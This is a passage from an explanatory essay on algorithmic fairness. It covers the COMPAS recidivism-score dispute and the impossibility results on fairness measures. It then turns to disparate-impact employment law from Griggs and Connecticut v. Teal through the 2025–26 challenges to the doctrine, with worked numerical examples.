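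The 45 percent figure depends on both the model and the rule for which scores count as flags. When the reporters counted only high scores, Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to be falsely flagged. The figure is also not a rate of wrongful detention, because the table does not show what judges did with the scores. Judges can give a score a lot of weight. According to ProPublica, a Wisconsin judge saw the scores of Paul Zilly, who had stolen a lawnmower and some tools, and sentenced him to two years in state prison instead of the agreed one year in county jail. The judge later cut the sentence to 18 months, which he thought he would probably have given without COMPAS. A study by Albright, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, found that judges with discretion over bail were more likely to go against a tool's recommendation and demand cash from Black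 defendants than from white defendants.

ProPublica also made an error in preparing the data. It left out people without a new arrest if COMPAS had scored them too recently for a full two-year follow-up, but kept equally recent cases with a new arrest. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that this raised the overall rate of new arrests from 36.2 to 45.1 percent. His correction hardly changes the false positive rate, which is calculated only from people without a new arrest, so ProPublica's main finding still holds. The share of flagged people who were arrested again changes more, falling from 61 percent to about 52 percent if the overall error rates stay the same.

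### Why the measures conflict

Later in 2016 the statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed why ProPublica and Northpointe could both be right about the numbers. Her result is an identity that links four quantities within any group:

- p is the base rate.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flags that are right, or one minus the false discovery rate.
- FNR is the false negative rate.
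- FPR is the false positive rate.

In a group of N people, pN have the trait, and the model correctly flags (1 − FNR)pN of them. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Multiplying these two expressions gives the number of wrong flags, and dividing by the (1 − p)N people without the trait gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

Suppose a model assesses two groups of 1,000 people with base rates of 50 and 30 percent. In both groups, 60 percent of the people it flags are true cases, and it misses 40 percent of the true cases.

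| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with the trait | 500 | 300 |
| Correctly flagged | 300 | 180 |
| Missed | 200 | 120 |
| Wrongly flagged | 200 | 120 |
| People without the trait | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

The model flags more people in group A because more people there have the trait. In both groups, 40 percent of flags are wrong, so group A also gets more wrong flags. Group A has fewer people without the trait, 500 compared with 700 in group B. Someone without the trait is therefore more than twice as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B.

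The model could have equal false positive rates for both groups, but another measure would have to change. To bring group A's rate down to 17 percent while keeping 60 percent of its flags correct, the model would have to miss 74 percent of the group's true cases. If it still missed only 40 percent of them, 78 percent of its flags in group A would have to be correct, so a flag would be stronger evidence about a member of group A than about a member of group B.

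The identity allows for a smaller disparity than the one in Broward County. The false positive rate for Black defendants was 1.91 times the rate for white defendants. The difference in base rates contributes a factor of 1.63, and the slightly more reliable flags for Black defendants contribute a factor of 0.85. The remaining factor of 1.38 arises because COMPAS missed a much smaller share of Black reoffenders than of white reoffenders. If it had missed the same share of reoffenders in both groups and its flags had been just as reliable, the ratio would have been about 1.39. Northpointe could answer that a single cut-off naturally misses fewer people in a group with higher scores, which may be true, but someone chose where to set that cut-off.

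### The impossibility theorem

Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related theorem in the same year, for scores instead of yes-or-no flags. Their three conditions are that the scores are calibrated within each group, that people with the trait have the same average score in every group, and that people without the trait also have the same average score in every group. Scores can meet all three only if the groups have equal base rates or the scores predict perfectly.

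The reasoning is short. Let the scores be probabilities from 0 to 1. If they are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate p. Let y be the average score of people with the trait and x the average score of people without it. Then py + (1 − p)x = p, which rearranges to

x = (1 − y) × p/(1 − p).

If scores are calibrated in two groups with different base rates, and people with the trait have the same average score in both, then people without the trait can have equal average scores only if prediction is perfect, with everyone who has the trait scoring 1 and everyone else scoring 0. For example, if people with the trait average 0.6 and the base rates are 50 and 30 percent, people without the trait average 0.40 in the first group and 0.17 in the second, the same gap as in the table.

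Green describes the two exceptions as exceedingly rare, so it matters whether near-equality would be good enough. Sometimes it would. With base rates of 50 and 48 percent and a y of 0.6 for both groups, x is 0.40 and 0.37, a difference few people would object to. With base rates of 50 and 30 percent, keeping the difference in x within five points requires a y of at least 0.91. COMPAS is far less accurate than that. In ProPublica's test, given one person who reoffended and one who didn't, it ranked them correctly only about 64 percent of the time. Kleinberg and his colleagues proved more generally that the three conditions can hold approximately only if base rates are approximately equal or prediction is approximately perfect. A regulator can accept larger gaps but has to justify their size.

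### Hedden's coins

The theorem is a problem only if fairness requires all the conflicting measures. Brian Hedden argued in 2021 that fairness does not require them all. He imagines people split between two rooms, each person holding a coin marked with its chance of landing heads. A program uses the marked number to predict how each coin will land and ignores which room it is in. Nobody could make a better-informed or more impartial prediction.

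In an invented example, room A contains ten people whose coins have an 80 percent chance of landing heads and ten whose coins have a 20 percent chance. Room B contains ten people whose coins have a 60 percent chance and ten whose coins have a 40 percent chance. The program predicts heads whenever the chance is above 50 percent. On average, ten coins land heads in each room, so the base rates are equal. But of the ten people whose coins land tails, the program wrongly predicts heads for two in room A and four in room B, giving false positive rates of 20 and 40 percent. Its predictions of heads are right 80 percent of the time in room A and 60 percent in room B.

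It's hard to see how the program has wronged anyone in room B. If it hasn't, fairness can't require equal false positive rates or equally reliable flags. Hedden examines eleven proposed measures and keeps only calibration within groups, which the program satisfies because a marked number means the same in both rooms. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks that if the same score had different evidential meaning in two groups, using it would amount to treating people differently because of their group.

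This is a convincing argument against treating unequal error rates as unfair in themselves, but it does not show that COMPAS is fair. The coins show their true chances and anyone can see how they land, but nobody knows a defendant's true chance of committing a crime, and police do not detect every crime. The rooms also have no history of injustice, and Lazar and Stone reply to Hedden that such a history can give us reason to care about how well a model performs for a real group.

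Another objection, from Lily Hu in 2025, is that an imperfect model may be calibrated for Black and white people but cannot be calibrated for every group they belong to, so a score does not mean the same thing regardless of group. In the Broward data, for example, ProPublica estimated that 61.2 percent of high-scoring men reoffended within two years, compared with 47.5 percent of high-scoring women. Northpointe offers a separate test for women, but the county did not use it. Unless women's high scores were mostly 8s and men's mostly 9s and 10s, COMPAS as Broward used it seems to have failed Hedden's own fairness test when applied to men and women. A defender of calibration therefore has to explain which groups count, which Hedden's coin example does not settle.

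### Hellman's use of error rates as evidence

Deborah Hellman gives error rates a more modest role. She argues that a score's reliability matters for what a court should believe, but that fairness also concerns what the court does. A court that detains people based on a score weighs the harm of jailing someone harmless against the harm of releasing someone dangerous, and it should weigh these harms the same way for Black and white defendants. Hellman therefore looks at the ratio of false positives to false negatives, which may reveal how the court weighs them.

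In Broward County there were 805 false positives and 532 false negatives among Black defendants, or about three wrong flags for every two missed cases. Among white defendants there were 349 and 461, or about three for every four. The county appears to have been more willing to risk flagging a harmless person when that person was Black. In the example with two groups of 1,000, the ratio is one to one in both groups, so Hellman's test would give no grounds for suspicion, although the false positive rates are 40 and 17 percent.

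Hellman regards an unequal ratio as a sign of unfairness, not unfairness itself, because it can have an innocent cause. Suppose 60 people in a group of 100 have a 60 percent risk of reoffending and the other 40 have a 40 percent risk. In a second group of 100, 40 people have the higher risk and 60 have the lower. A court that flags everyone above 50 percent weighs the errors identically for both groups. On average, it wrongly flags 24 people and misses 16 in the first group, and wrongly flags 16 and misses 24 in the second. The ratios of wrong flags to misses are 1.5 and 0.67, a wider gap than in Broward County.

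Hedden denies that fairness requires equal error rates, and Hellman does not claim that it does, so they disagree less than it appears. On Hellman's view, though, an auditor should also ask who set the cut-off, whether the data on one group are worse, and whether officials would tolerate the same wrong flags for white defendants. ProPublica took a step in this direction by controlling for prior offences, age, sex, the seriousness of the charge and later arrests, and found that black defendants were still 45 percent more likely to receive a medium or high score. This is better evidence of a problem with the model than the raw error rates, although the reporters did not control for many of the things the questionnaire covers, such as education and employment.

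Asking the public may not settle which fairness measure to use. In *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026) surveyed 85 people about a hypothetical cancer-detection model for two racial groups. Participants preferred equal accuracy when they had no information about differences between the groups. When they learned that models trained on each group separately had performed unequally, they tended to judge a model trained on both groups fairer if it preserved that difference. Their answers depended on what they thought caused the gap, which experts also disagree about.

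### Green's way out

Green thinks that both sides of the COMPAS dispute focused too narrowly on the moment of decision. He asks what would happen if a risk tool never made mistakes. In the example, it would flag all 500 people with the trait in group A, all 300 in group B, and nobody else, so it would be calibrated and have equal error rates. But if everyone flagged were jailed, half of group A and 30 percent of group B would go to jail. Green attributes the higher crime risk of Black Americans to past and present discrimination, so he believes that even this tool would punish Black communities for an injustice they had suffered. A court could answer that it also owes protection to possible victims, many of whom live in the same communities, but perfect accuracy would still not end the argument about fairness.

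Green draws on the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson and the legal scholars Martha Minow and Joseph Fishkin to propose two kinds of reform. One reduces the group differences behind the base rates. He cites evidence that wider access to education, welfare and affordable housing lowers crime, and he would decriminalise conduct that legislators originally outlawed to subjugate minorities. If such policies reduced the base rate in group A from 50 to 40 percent, and the model's positive predictive value and false negative rate stayed the same, the group's false positive rate would fall from 40 to 27 percent. At a base rate of 30 percent, the gap with group B would disappear.

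The other kind of reform reduces the harm attached to a high score. Suppose the same numbers describe a model that predicts missed court dates, which COMPAS also scores, and a flag leads to a text-message reminder instead of detention. The false positive rates are still 40 and 17 percent, because the identity does not depend on what happens after a flag, but the people wrongly flagged now receive only a message they didn't need. If they were detained for 20 days instead, the 200 in group A would lose 4,000 days in total and the 120 in group B would lose 2,400. That is an average of 8 days for each person in group A who would have come to court anyway, and 3.4 days in group B.

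The people with a serious complaint are now those the model misses, since they get no reminder. In the example, it misses 40 percent of the people in each group who need one. If it made the same errors as COMPAS in Broward County, it would miss 48 percent of the white defendants who needed a reminder and 28 percent of the Black defendants who did, so white defendants would be the disadvantaged group instead.

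Suppose also that a reminder prevents a quarter of missed court dates. Reminding only the flagged people prevents 75 missed dates in group A and 45 in group B. Reminding all 2,000 people prevents 125 and 75, but takes 1,200 more messages. The county would do better without a model, and there would be no conflict between fairness measures.

Most alternatives to detention cost more than a text message, but Green has some evidence that courts can safely detain fewer people. Several jurisdictions stopped seeking detention for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies and observed no increase in reoffending. He also cites research by Dobbie and colleagues, who found that detention prevents some crime while it lasts but makes later crime more likely, with no net effect on crime.

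Green's reforms do not help a judge who must decide tomorrow whether to release a man charged with a violent attack. The base rates will not have changed by then, and the judge may have no safe alternative to jail. Scarcity causes a similar problem even when being flagged brings a benefit. Suppose the 800 people with the trait in the two groups need residential treatment, and the county gives its only 800 places to the 800 people the model flags. Then 320 people who need treatment go without, because 320 places go to people who don't need it. Unless the model improves, changing the cut-offs mostly moves these losses from some people to others. The county still has to choose a fairness measure, as Amsterdam did when it built a model to select welfare applications for investigation.

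One option is to use a different cut-off for each group. The philosopher Robert Long argues that this can be fair where the same error harms one group more. For example, a poor defendant may lose a job because of a week in jail. But Green warns that an explicitly higher cut-off for Black defendants would in many cases be disparate treatment under US law.

Green's proposal is therefore better understood as lowering the stakes of the conflict than as resolving it, and he accepts the mathematical result. The proposal also shifts duties to legislators and county officials, who can do something about both the gap in base rates and the use of detention. A judge cannot reduce that gap, and Northpointe cannot abolish detention.

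### What fairness costs in accuracy

Many critics of fairness constraints argue that the constraints make the public less safe. If a court will detain 100 people and its risk estimates are right, it prevents the most crime by detaining the 100 with the highest risk. A constraint that changes the list replaces a higher-risk person with a lower-risk one. Sam Corbett-Davies and colleagues concluded in 2017 that satisfying common definitions of fairness therefore means giving up some public safety, at least in theory.

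A developer may be able to reduce racial disparity with little loss of accuracy by leaving out some data. Jabri (2019), in *Predictive Power at What Cost?*, studied defendants in Broward County from 2013 to 2016 and found that adding data about their neighbourhoods barely improved predictions but substantially widened the racial gap in false positive rates.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice*, go further and deny that the usual measure of accuracy shows a real loss from making a model fairer. They used ProPublica's 60,789 records of COMPAS scores and a smaller set of follow-up data on new arrests. They trained a standard statistical model, then adjusted it to flag Black people and others at similar rates. Its accuracy on the outcome it had to predict fell from 76 to 53 percent for Black people and from 82 to 78 percent for everyone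 else.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that this loss is largely an illusion, because the models predict arrests and courts want to know about crimes. Black people make up 29 percent of drug arrests in the United States but an estimated 12.5 percent of illegal drug users. If police arrest Black people more often for the same conduct, a model can become worse at predicting arrests without becoming worse at predicting crime.

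Their follow-up results are less encouraging about the adjusted model. The standard model flagged 218 of 621 Black people and 82 of 623 others, while the adjusted model flagged 14 and 9. The adjusted model achieved similar rates for the two groups by flagging almost nobody, and it missed about 95 percent of the people in each group who were arrested again. A court could get nearly the same result by giving up the tool, an option the authors think their findings may also support.

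A second adjustment, meant to equalise error rates, makes a better case for them. In the follow-up data, the false positive rate fell from 27 to 8 percent for Black people and from 10 to 3 percent for others, while the share of predictions about new arrests that were correct fell by less than one percentage point in either group. But the share of people with a new arrest whom the model missed rose from 24 to 51 percent among Black people and from 50 to 72 percent among others. Overall accuracy hardly changed because it counts a wrong flag and a missed case as equally bad. Someone who thinks a missed violent offender is much worse than a needless detention would still consider the adjustment harmful, while someone with the opposite view would consider it a large improvement.

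Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also report that a standard model amplifies the racial disparity in its training data by about a fifth. They trained the model on the scores that COMPAS gave to people in Broward County, not on the data Northpointe used to build COMPAS. The result suggests that a model trained on COMPAS scores would be more skewed than the scores, but not that COMPAS amplified the bias in its own training data.

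Their argument about arrests matters more and conflicts with Green's account. Green holds that oppression gives Black Americans a higher risk of committing crimes, and that biased policing explains only part of the gap in arrests. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai know of no evidence that Black people commit crimes at a significantly higher rate. If they are right, the base rates of crime may be nearly equal, and the theorem would not prevent a tool from satisfying all the measures when predicting crime, even though it does prevent this for arrests.

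Northpointe's defence would also be weaker. Suppose 60 percent of flags in each group lead to a new arrest, but a fifth of the arrests in group A would not have happened if police had treated it like group B. With equal policing, only 48 percent of flags in group A would have led to an arrest. So a tool could be calibrated for arrests and still overstate the risk that Black defendants will commit a crime. But no one has reliable data on crimes that never led to an arrest, as Cofone and Khern-am-nuai acknowledge, so neither they nor their critics can show whether the adjusted models predict crime as well as the standard one.

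## Connecticut v. Teal: whether a fair total excuses an unfair stage

The measures in the COMPAS dispute all apply to a single score. Employers usually select people in several stages, and a group that does badly at one stage may do well at the next. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), the Supreme Court had to decide whether an employer can defend an unfair stage by showing that the overall result was fair.

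The case arose under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main US law against employment discrimination. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Court had held that Title VII covers disparate impact as well as intentional discrimination. Duke Power had confined its Black employees to the labour department, then began to require a high school diploma or passing marks on two aptitude tests for transfers out of it. These requirements held back a disproportionate number of Black employees. Nobody had proved that the company meant to discriminate, but it lost because it had not shown that the requirements were related to the work. After *Griggs*, a claimant had to show that a neutral practice had a significantly discriminatory effect, and the employer then had to show that the practice was related to the job.

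### The test and the promotions

Winnie Teal and three other Black employees of a Connecticut welfare agency had worked as provisional supervisors for almost two years. To keep the job permanently, they had to pass a written test, which the agency gave in December 1978. All four failed and were no longer considered for the job. They sued in April 1979, arguing that the test excluded Black candidates disproportionately and was not related to the job.

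More than a year later, about a month before the trial, the agency promoted 46 of the candidates who had passed. It considered their past work, their supervisors' recommendations and, to a lesser extent, seniority. It then applied what the appeals court called an affirmative-action programme, a description the state disputed.

| | Black candidates | White candidates | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took the test | 48 | 259 | |
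| Passed | 26 | 206 | |
| Won promotion | 11 | 35 | |
| Pass rate | 54.2% | 79.5% | 0.68 |
| Promotion rate among those who passed | 42.3% | 17.0% | 2.49 |
| Promotion rate overall | 22.9% | 13.5% | 1.70 |

The test failed the four-fifths rule, since the Black pass rate was 68 percent of the white pass rate. But among candidates who passed, Black candidates were about two and a half times as likely as white candidates to be promoted. Across both stages, Black candidates were therefore 1.70 times as likely to be promoted (0.68 × 2.49 ≈ 1.70).

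Calling this total fair is a little generous, because white candidates were promoted at 59 percent of the rate for Black candidates. The whole process therefore also fails the four-fifths rule, with white candidates as the disadvantaged group. But the numbers are small. If the agency had promoted 7 Black and 39 white candidates, the rates would have been nearly equal, at 14.6 and 15.1 percent.

The trial court ruled for the state because of the overall figures. The appeals court reversed, and the Supreme Court agreed with the appeals court, five to four.

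### The individual's chance and the group's total

Justice William Brennan, writing for the majority, relied on a clause of Title VII that forbids an employer to classify its staff in any way that would deprive "any individual of employment opportunities" because of race. He read "opportunities" to include the chance to compete for a promotion as well as the promotion itself. If the test was irrelevant to the job, it had denied Teal that chance, and the agency could not restore it by promoting other people. Brennan cited an earlier case about a company that refused to hire mothers of preschool children. Women made up 75 to 80 percent of its employees in that job, but this did not help the mother it had turned away.

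The ruling did not establish that the test was unlawful. The state could still try to show that it measured skills a supervisor needs.

Justice Lewis Powell, in dissent, argued that disparate impact is by nature a claim about groups, so nobody can prove it from one person's result. A claimant shows that a process rejects a disproportionate share of her group, and a court infers that she was probably a victim of whatever caused the disparity. Powell thought that claimants who rely on group figures for one stage must let the employer answer with group figures for the whole process. In his view, to find an unfavourable impact on Black candidates in this case was "to ignore reality".

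He was right that the individual's chance to compete does not explain the whole doctrine. Fifty-three white candidates also failed the test. If the test was irrelevant to the job, they lost the same chance as Teal, but they had no disparate impact claim because white candidates as a group had done well. Four white employees joined the lawsuit, but they relied on a state law that required promotion tests to be job related for everyone.

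A good total need not end the case. The majority's position is coherent if group figures trigger the employer's duty to justify a test, and if the employer owes that justification to each person the test excluded. Suppose the agency had tested its candidates on sailing and then promoted extra Black candidates from among those who passed. The total would look fine, but Teal would still have lost her post for a reason unrelated to the work.

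The state also had some support from the federal government. In 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, and three other agencies adopted guidelines that contain the four-fifths rule. The guidelines also say that the agencies will not usually act against one part of a selection process if the whole process has no adverse impact. The majority replied that this was a policy about which cases to bring, and that it left individuals free to sue. The Justice Department supported the state in court, but the EEOC declined to join the department's brief.

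Powell's most practical objection, made in a footnote, is that an employer can avoid the ruling by merging the test score with other factors into one decision, so that only the final promotions count. With 46 posts to fill, the agency could then have satisfied the four-fifths rule by promoting 6 Black and 40 white candidates, at rates of 12.5 and 15.4 percent. That is five fewer Black supervisors than it actually appointed.

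This is a weakness in a rule about stages, because the employer decides what the stages are. But when the stages are merged, a low test score no longer eliminates someone whose supervisors think highly of her. Teal, who had been in the job for almost two years, might well have benefited from that. So an employer who avoids the ruling by merging stages still gives some candidates part of what the majority wanted for them.

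### When every stage passes and the total fails

Small disparities can also add up across stages. Suppose 1,000 people from each of two groups apply for a job and go through a CV screen, an online test and an interview. At each stage, 68 percent of the remaining applicants from group A pass, compared with 80 percent from group B. The ratio is 0.85 each time, so every stage satisfies the four-fifths rule.

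| | Group A | Group B | Ratio so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 | |
| After the CV screen | 680 | 800 | 0.85 |
| After the online test | 462 | 640 | 0.72 |
| After the interview | 314 | 512 | 0.61 |

The overall ratio is the product of the ratios at each stage, so three stages with a ratio of 0.85 each give an overall ratio of 0.61. Even two such stages give 0.72, which fails the four-fifths rule. For an overall ratio of 0.80, each of three equally skewed stages needs a ratio of at least 0.93, and each of five needs at least 0.96.

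The multiplication works only with pass rates among the people who reach each stage. A software company that tests its product on a full pool of applicants may get a different figure. If the CV screen and the online test tend to reject the same people, the test will remove few applicants who passed the screen, and the total will be better than the product of the two separate figures. An auditor therefore needs counts from the employer's actual process and cannot multiply the results from each supplier's brochure.

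### Fair decisions that combine badly

The four-fifths rule is a crude measure of group fairness, but individual fairness doesn't combine any better. Dwork and Ilvento (2018) show in *Fairness Under Composition* that decisions can each give similar people similar chances while their combination does not.

Their main example is a website with space for one advertisement. One advertiser offers jobs and another sells household goods, and the household advertiser wins whenever both bid for the same person. Let h be the probability that the household advertiser bids for someone, and j the probability that the job advertiser does. That person sees the job advertisement with probability

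(1 − h) × j.

Suppose two women are equally qualified, and the job advertiser bids for each with a probability of 0.8. One of them has just had a baby, so the household advertiser bids for her with a probability of 0.9, compared with 0.2 for the other. The new mother sees the job advertisement 8 percent of the time and the other woman 64 percent of the time. The job advertiser has treated them identically, and although the household advertiser has not, the women differ in what they are likely to buy.

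Dwork and Ilvento prove that this can happen with any two tasks, apart from trivial cases, and with any rule for choosing between competing bids. Not all fair decisions combine unfairly. For example, if the household advertiser bid equally often for both women, they would see the job advertisement equally often too. But a website cannot promise fair results just because each advertiser has promised to be fair.

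The website can restore the guarantee by first drawing one of the advertisers by lottery, with the same odds for every visitor, and then letting only that advertiser decide. If each advertiser is equally likely to be drawn, both women see the job advertisement 40 percent of the time. However, the advertising space is empty more often. The woman without a baby used to see one of the advertisements 84 percent of the time and now sees one only 50 percent of the time. *Individual Fairness in Advertising Auctions through Inverse Proportionality* (2020) describes cases, on websites with many kinds of advertisers, where fairness in every category at once leaves all users worse off than an arrangement that is unfair in some categories.

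Group statistics may not reveal the problem. Suppose 100 qualified men and 100 qualified women visit the site, 40 of the women are new mothers, and the household advertiser outbids everyone for the mothers. The job advertiser reaches 50 men but fewer women, so it bids more for women until it reaches 50 of them too, all from the 60 who aren't new mothers. The rates for men and women are now equal, but none of the mothers see the job ad. The company in Brennan's example hired in a similar pattern, but it had an explicit rule against mothers. Here nobody has such a rule, and the job advertiser may not be allowed to collect the data that would reveal the pattern.

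In other settings, the total matters more than any of its parts. A student who applies to several colleges mainly needs one of them to accept her. Suppose one student has a 20 percent chance at each college and another has a 10 percent chance, and this difference fairly reflects their qualifications. If both apply to the same five colleges and the decisions are independent, their chances of at least one acceptance are 67 and 41 percent. The gap grows from 10 points to 26, although each college is fair. With 40 applications each, the gap would almost vanish because both students would be nearly certain of a place. Dwork and Ilvento show that adding another fair college does no harm to overall fairness if every student already has at least an even chance of a place somewhere and also has at least an even chance at the new college.

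Teal had to pass every stage, so she could not make up for her test result the way a college applicant can make up for one rejection with an acceptance elsewhere. This is another reason to examine a pass-or-fail stage separately, whatever the final figures are.

### Pipelines and naive audits

In the advertising example, two different tasks compete for the same person. *Individual Fairness in Pipelines* (Dwork, Ilvento and Jagadeesan, 2020) instead studies successive stages of selection for one purpose. People drop out along the way, and what happens to those who remain can depend on who else is left.

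Suppose a company divides ten equally qualified applicants into two teams of five and tosses a coin to decide which team to hire. If it hires the first team, a manager later gives every member a bonus. If it hires the second, nobody gets one. Every applicant had the same 50 percent chance of a job, and the manager treats all members of the hired team alike, so an auditor who checks the two stages separately will find nothing wrong. Yet among those hired, the chance of a bonus is 100 percent for the first team and zero for the second, which is the largest possible difference between equally qualified people.

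A company can produce a milder version of this result with good intentions. Suppose it places each minority employee on a team with a more experienced mentor and later promotes the best performer on each team. The mentors will tend to be promoted. A company that wanted to hold minority employees back could use the same arrangement, and separate audits of hiring and promotion would not expose it.

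An audit of the whole pipeline would catch the unfair bonuses, but it makes almost any later unfairness look small when the chance of selection is low. Suppose Alice and Bob are similar enough that their chances may differ by no more than ten percentage points, and each has a 10 percent chance of being hired. Once hired, Alice has a 90 percent chance of promotion and Bob has 10 percent. Their chances of promotion measured from the start are 9 percent and 1 percent, a permissible difference of eight points, even though the difference once they are hired is 80 points.

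Dwork and colleagues think that where to start measuring fairness depends on the setting. When promotion comes long after hiring, employees will compare their prospects, so promotion should be fair among those hired. When interviews immediately follow a CV screen and only the final offer matters, it may be enough to measure fairness from the start of the process. Averages can also mislead, since two people may have the same 70 percent overall chance of promotion even though one knows on the first day whether she will get it and the other has to wait.

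To restore a guarantee, the designers of the early stages must account for the later ones. They need to know the range of rules that managers may use for bonuses or promotions, but not the exact rule, which a company may want to change as the market changes. They must then give similar applicants similar chances of joining each kind of team that those rules could treat differently. If bonuses may depend on team size, for example, two equally qualified applicants need about the same chance of joining a large team. The guarantee does not cover a manager who changes the rule after seeing who is on the team, for instance by making all bonuses equal because he dislikes the person who would have received the largest.

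The order in which an employer considers applicants also matters. If it interviews them as they come and stops when the posts are full, it favours those who hear about the job early, often from friends at the company. Dwork and Ilvento show that considering applicants in random order solves this problem when the employer knows how many there are. When it doesn't know, and applicants may come in the worst possible order, no procedure can guarantee fairness. An employer can avoid this by setting a closing date and then considering the applicants in random order.

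These remedies require someone with authority over more than one stage. A manager who awards bonuses may not know that software screened the applicants, and the company that sold the software usually does not control bonuses. Most of the duty therefore falls on the employer, who can obtain records from every stage and change how the stages work together.

### Naming a particular practice

Claimants also have to decide whether to challenge one stage of a selection process or its overall result. In *Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio* (1989), workers at an Alaskan salmon cannery showed that most cannery workers were nonwhite, while most people in the company's other jobs were white. The Supreme Court held that these figures were not enough and that the workers had to identify the specific practice that caused the disparity.

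In the Civil Rights Act of 1991, Congress reversed other parts of that decision but kept the requirement that a claimant show that each practice she challenges causes a disparate impact. The employer must then demonstrate that the practice is job related and consistent with business necessity. If it does, the claimant can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an alternative that would serve its needs with less impact. The Act's one exception is that the court may treat a whole decision process as a single practice if the claimant can demonstrate that its elements are "not capable of separation for analysis".

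An applicant can sometimes challenge an opaque tool without knowing how it works. Suppose a program scores every applicant and the employer rejects everyone who scores below 60. A rejected applicant can name the score and its cut-off as the practice she is challenging and compare the pass rates of different groups, as Teal did. The employer would have a poor argument that each of the hundreds of pieces of data the program uses is a separate practice, because the employer chose, and can replace, the program as a whole.

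Challenging a score becomes harder when a recruiter sees it next to a CV, a reference and a personality test result, and then makes one decision, because the hiring figures show only the overall result. The applicant can invoke the exception, but she has to prove that the elements are inseparable, and the employer holds the records she needs. If those records include every score, an expert may be able to estimate how much difference the scores made, which would make the elements separable and defeat her argument. The lawsuit against Workday, whose screening software many employers use, raises several of these problems.

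The rule also handles several slightly skewed tests less well than one bad test. In the example with three stages, group A ends up with 61 percent of group B's success rate, but no stage falls below 80 percent. The exception is unlikely to help because the stages are easy to separate. A claimant would have to persuade a court that a ratio of 0.85 at a single stage is itself a disparate impact. She might succeed, since the four-fifths rule is only a guideline and a disparity in a large pool of applicants is unlikely to be due to chance.

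### The attack on disparate impact since 2025

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which aims to end the use of disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026). A 2026 federal credit rule addresses the doctrine in lending. For employment, the main document is *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), a 9 June opinion by the Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department office that gives legal advice to the executive branch. The EEOC had requested the opinion, and the office concluded that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional.

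The office's central argument is that employers will adjust their decisions by race if they risk a lawsuit whenever a hiring practice affects one group more than another, as almost every practice does. It argues that the Constitution does not allow the government to push employers into doing so. The office cites New Haven, which discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates had done better. The Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that the city had violated Title VII.

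The office would therefore treat a disparity only as a way of detecting likely intentional discrimination, and it sets three limits on claims:

- An employer has to show only that a practice is "rational, convenient, or helpful" for a valid business purpose. Aptitude tests, background checks and similar requirements count as job related unless a claimant shows otherwise.
- The claimant must prove that the particular practice caused the disparity, as opposed to outside factors or the employer's other practices.
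- The claimant must also identify an alternative with less impact that would serve the employer equally well, including on cost.

The office's limits would change the result of a case like *Teal* today, although the office never discusses *Teal*. Teal and her colleagues could still meet the causation requirement, because they challenged one test with known pass rates. They would probably lose on the other two points, because a court would presume that a written test for supervisors is job related, and they would have to find a replacement that is equally good and equally cheap. A claimant could still challenge a single stage but would seldom win.

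The opinion is hard to reconcile with *Griggs*, because the office counts high school graduation requirements and aptitude tests as job related, and the Court struck down these kinds of requirements in 1971. The office explains that there was at least a serious risk of intentional discrimination at Duke Power, given the company's history of segregation. That may be true, but the Court decided the case on the premise that no one had shown such intent. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) reads the opinion as a call for the Court to "update" *Griggs*, which seems fair.

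The law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson published a reply in November 2026, *Affirming the Constitutionality of Title VII Disparate Impact Doctrine*. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026), they argue that the office misdescribes how the standard works, because Title VII does not demand racial proportionality and lets an employer with a disparity keep a practice it can justify. They add that Congress wrote the standard into the statute, that the Supreme Court has applied it for decades, and that the office offers no evidence that the standard forces employers to discriminate.

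Kim and Johnson have the stronger argument about the text, since "business necessity" is a strange phrase for anything an employer finds convenient. The worry about incentives is better founded, and *Teal* itself provides some support for it. The Connecticut agency apparently set its pass mark at 65 to reduce the racial gap, and it may have considered race in the promotions it made just before the trial. Such compensation can also harm individuals. In an example equivalent to one from Dwork and Ilvento, a group of 10 people and a group of 50 with the same spread of ability compete for 20 places. If a rule reserves half the places for the smaller group, all 10 of its members get one, compared with 10 of the other 50. Some people in the larger group then have at most a 20 percent chance, while equally able people in the smaller group are certain of a place.

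But the ruling in *Teal* reduces this incentive. Balancing the final numbers does not protect an employer from disparate impact claims about its test, so it is safer to use a test it can justify. Powell's approach would have rewarded the agency for balancing the numbers. Anyone who shares the office's concern about hiring by race therefore has a reason to prefer the majority's rule to the dissent's, at least where the stages are separate.

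The opinion binds the EEOC but not courts, and workers can still bring claims, according to Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact*. Its practical effect depends on what the EEOC does. In October 2026 the commission voted to withdraw its 2012 guidance on applicants with criminal records, as Colvin (2026) reports in *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance*. It has also sent the White House a proposal to withdraw its decades-old hiring guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. Without these guidelines, employers would lose the four-fifths rule as an official benchmark, and workers who object to an automated CV review would depend more on private lawsuits.

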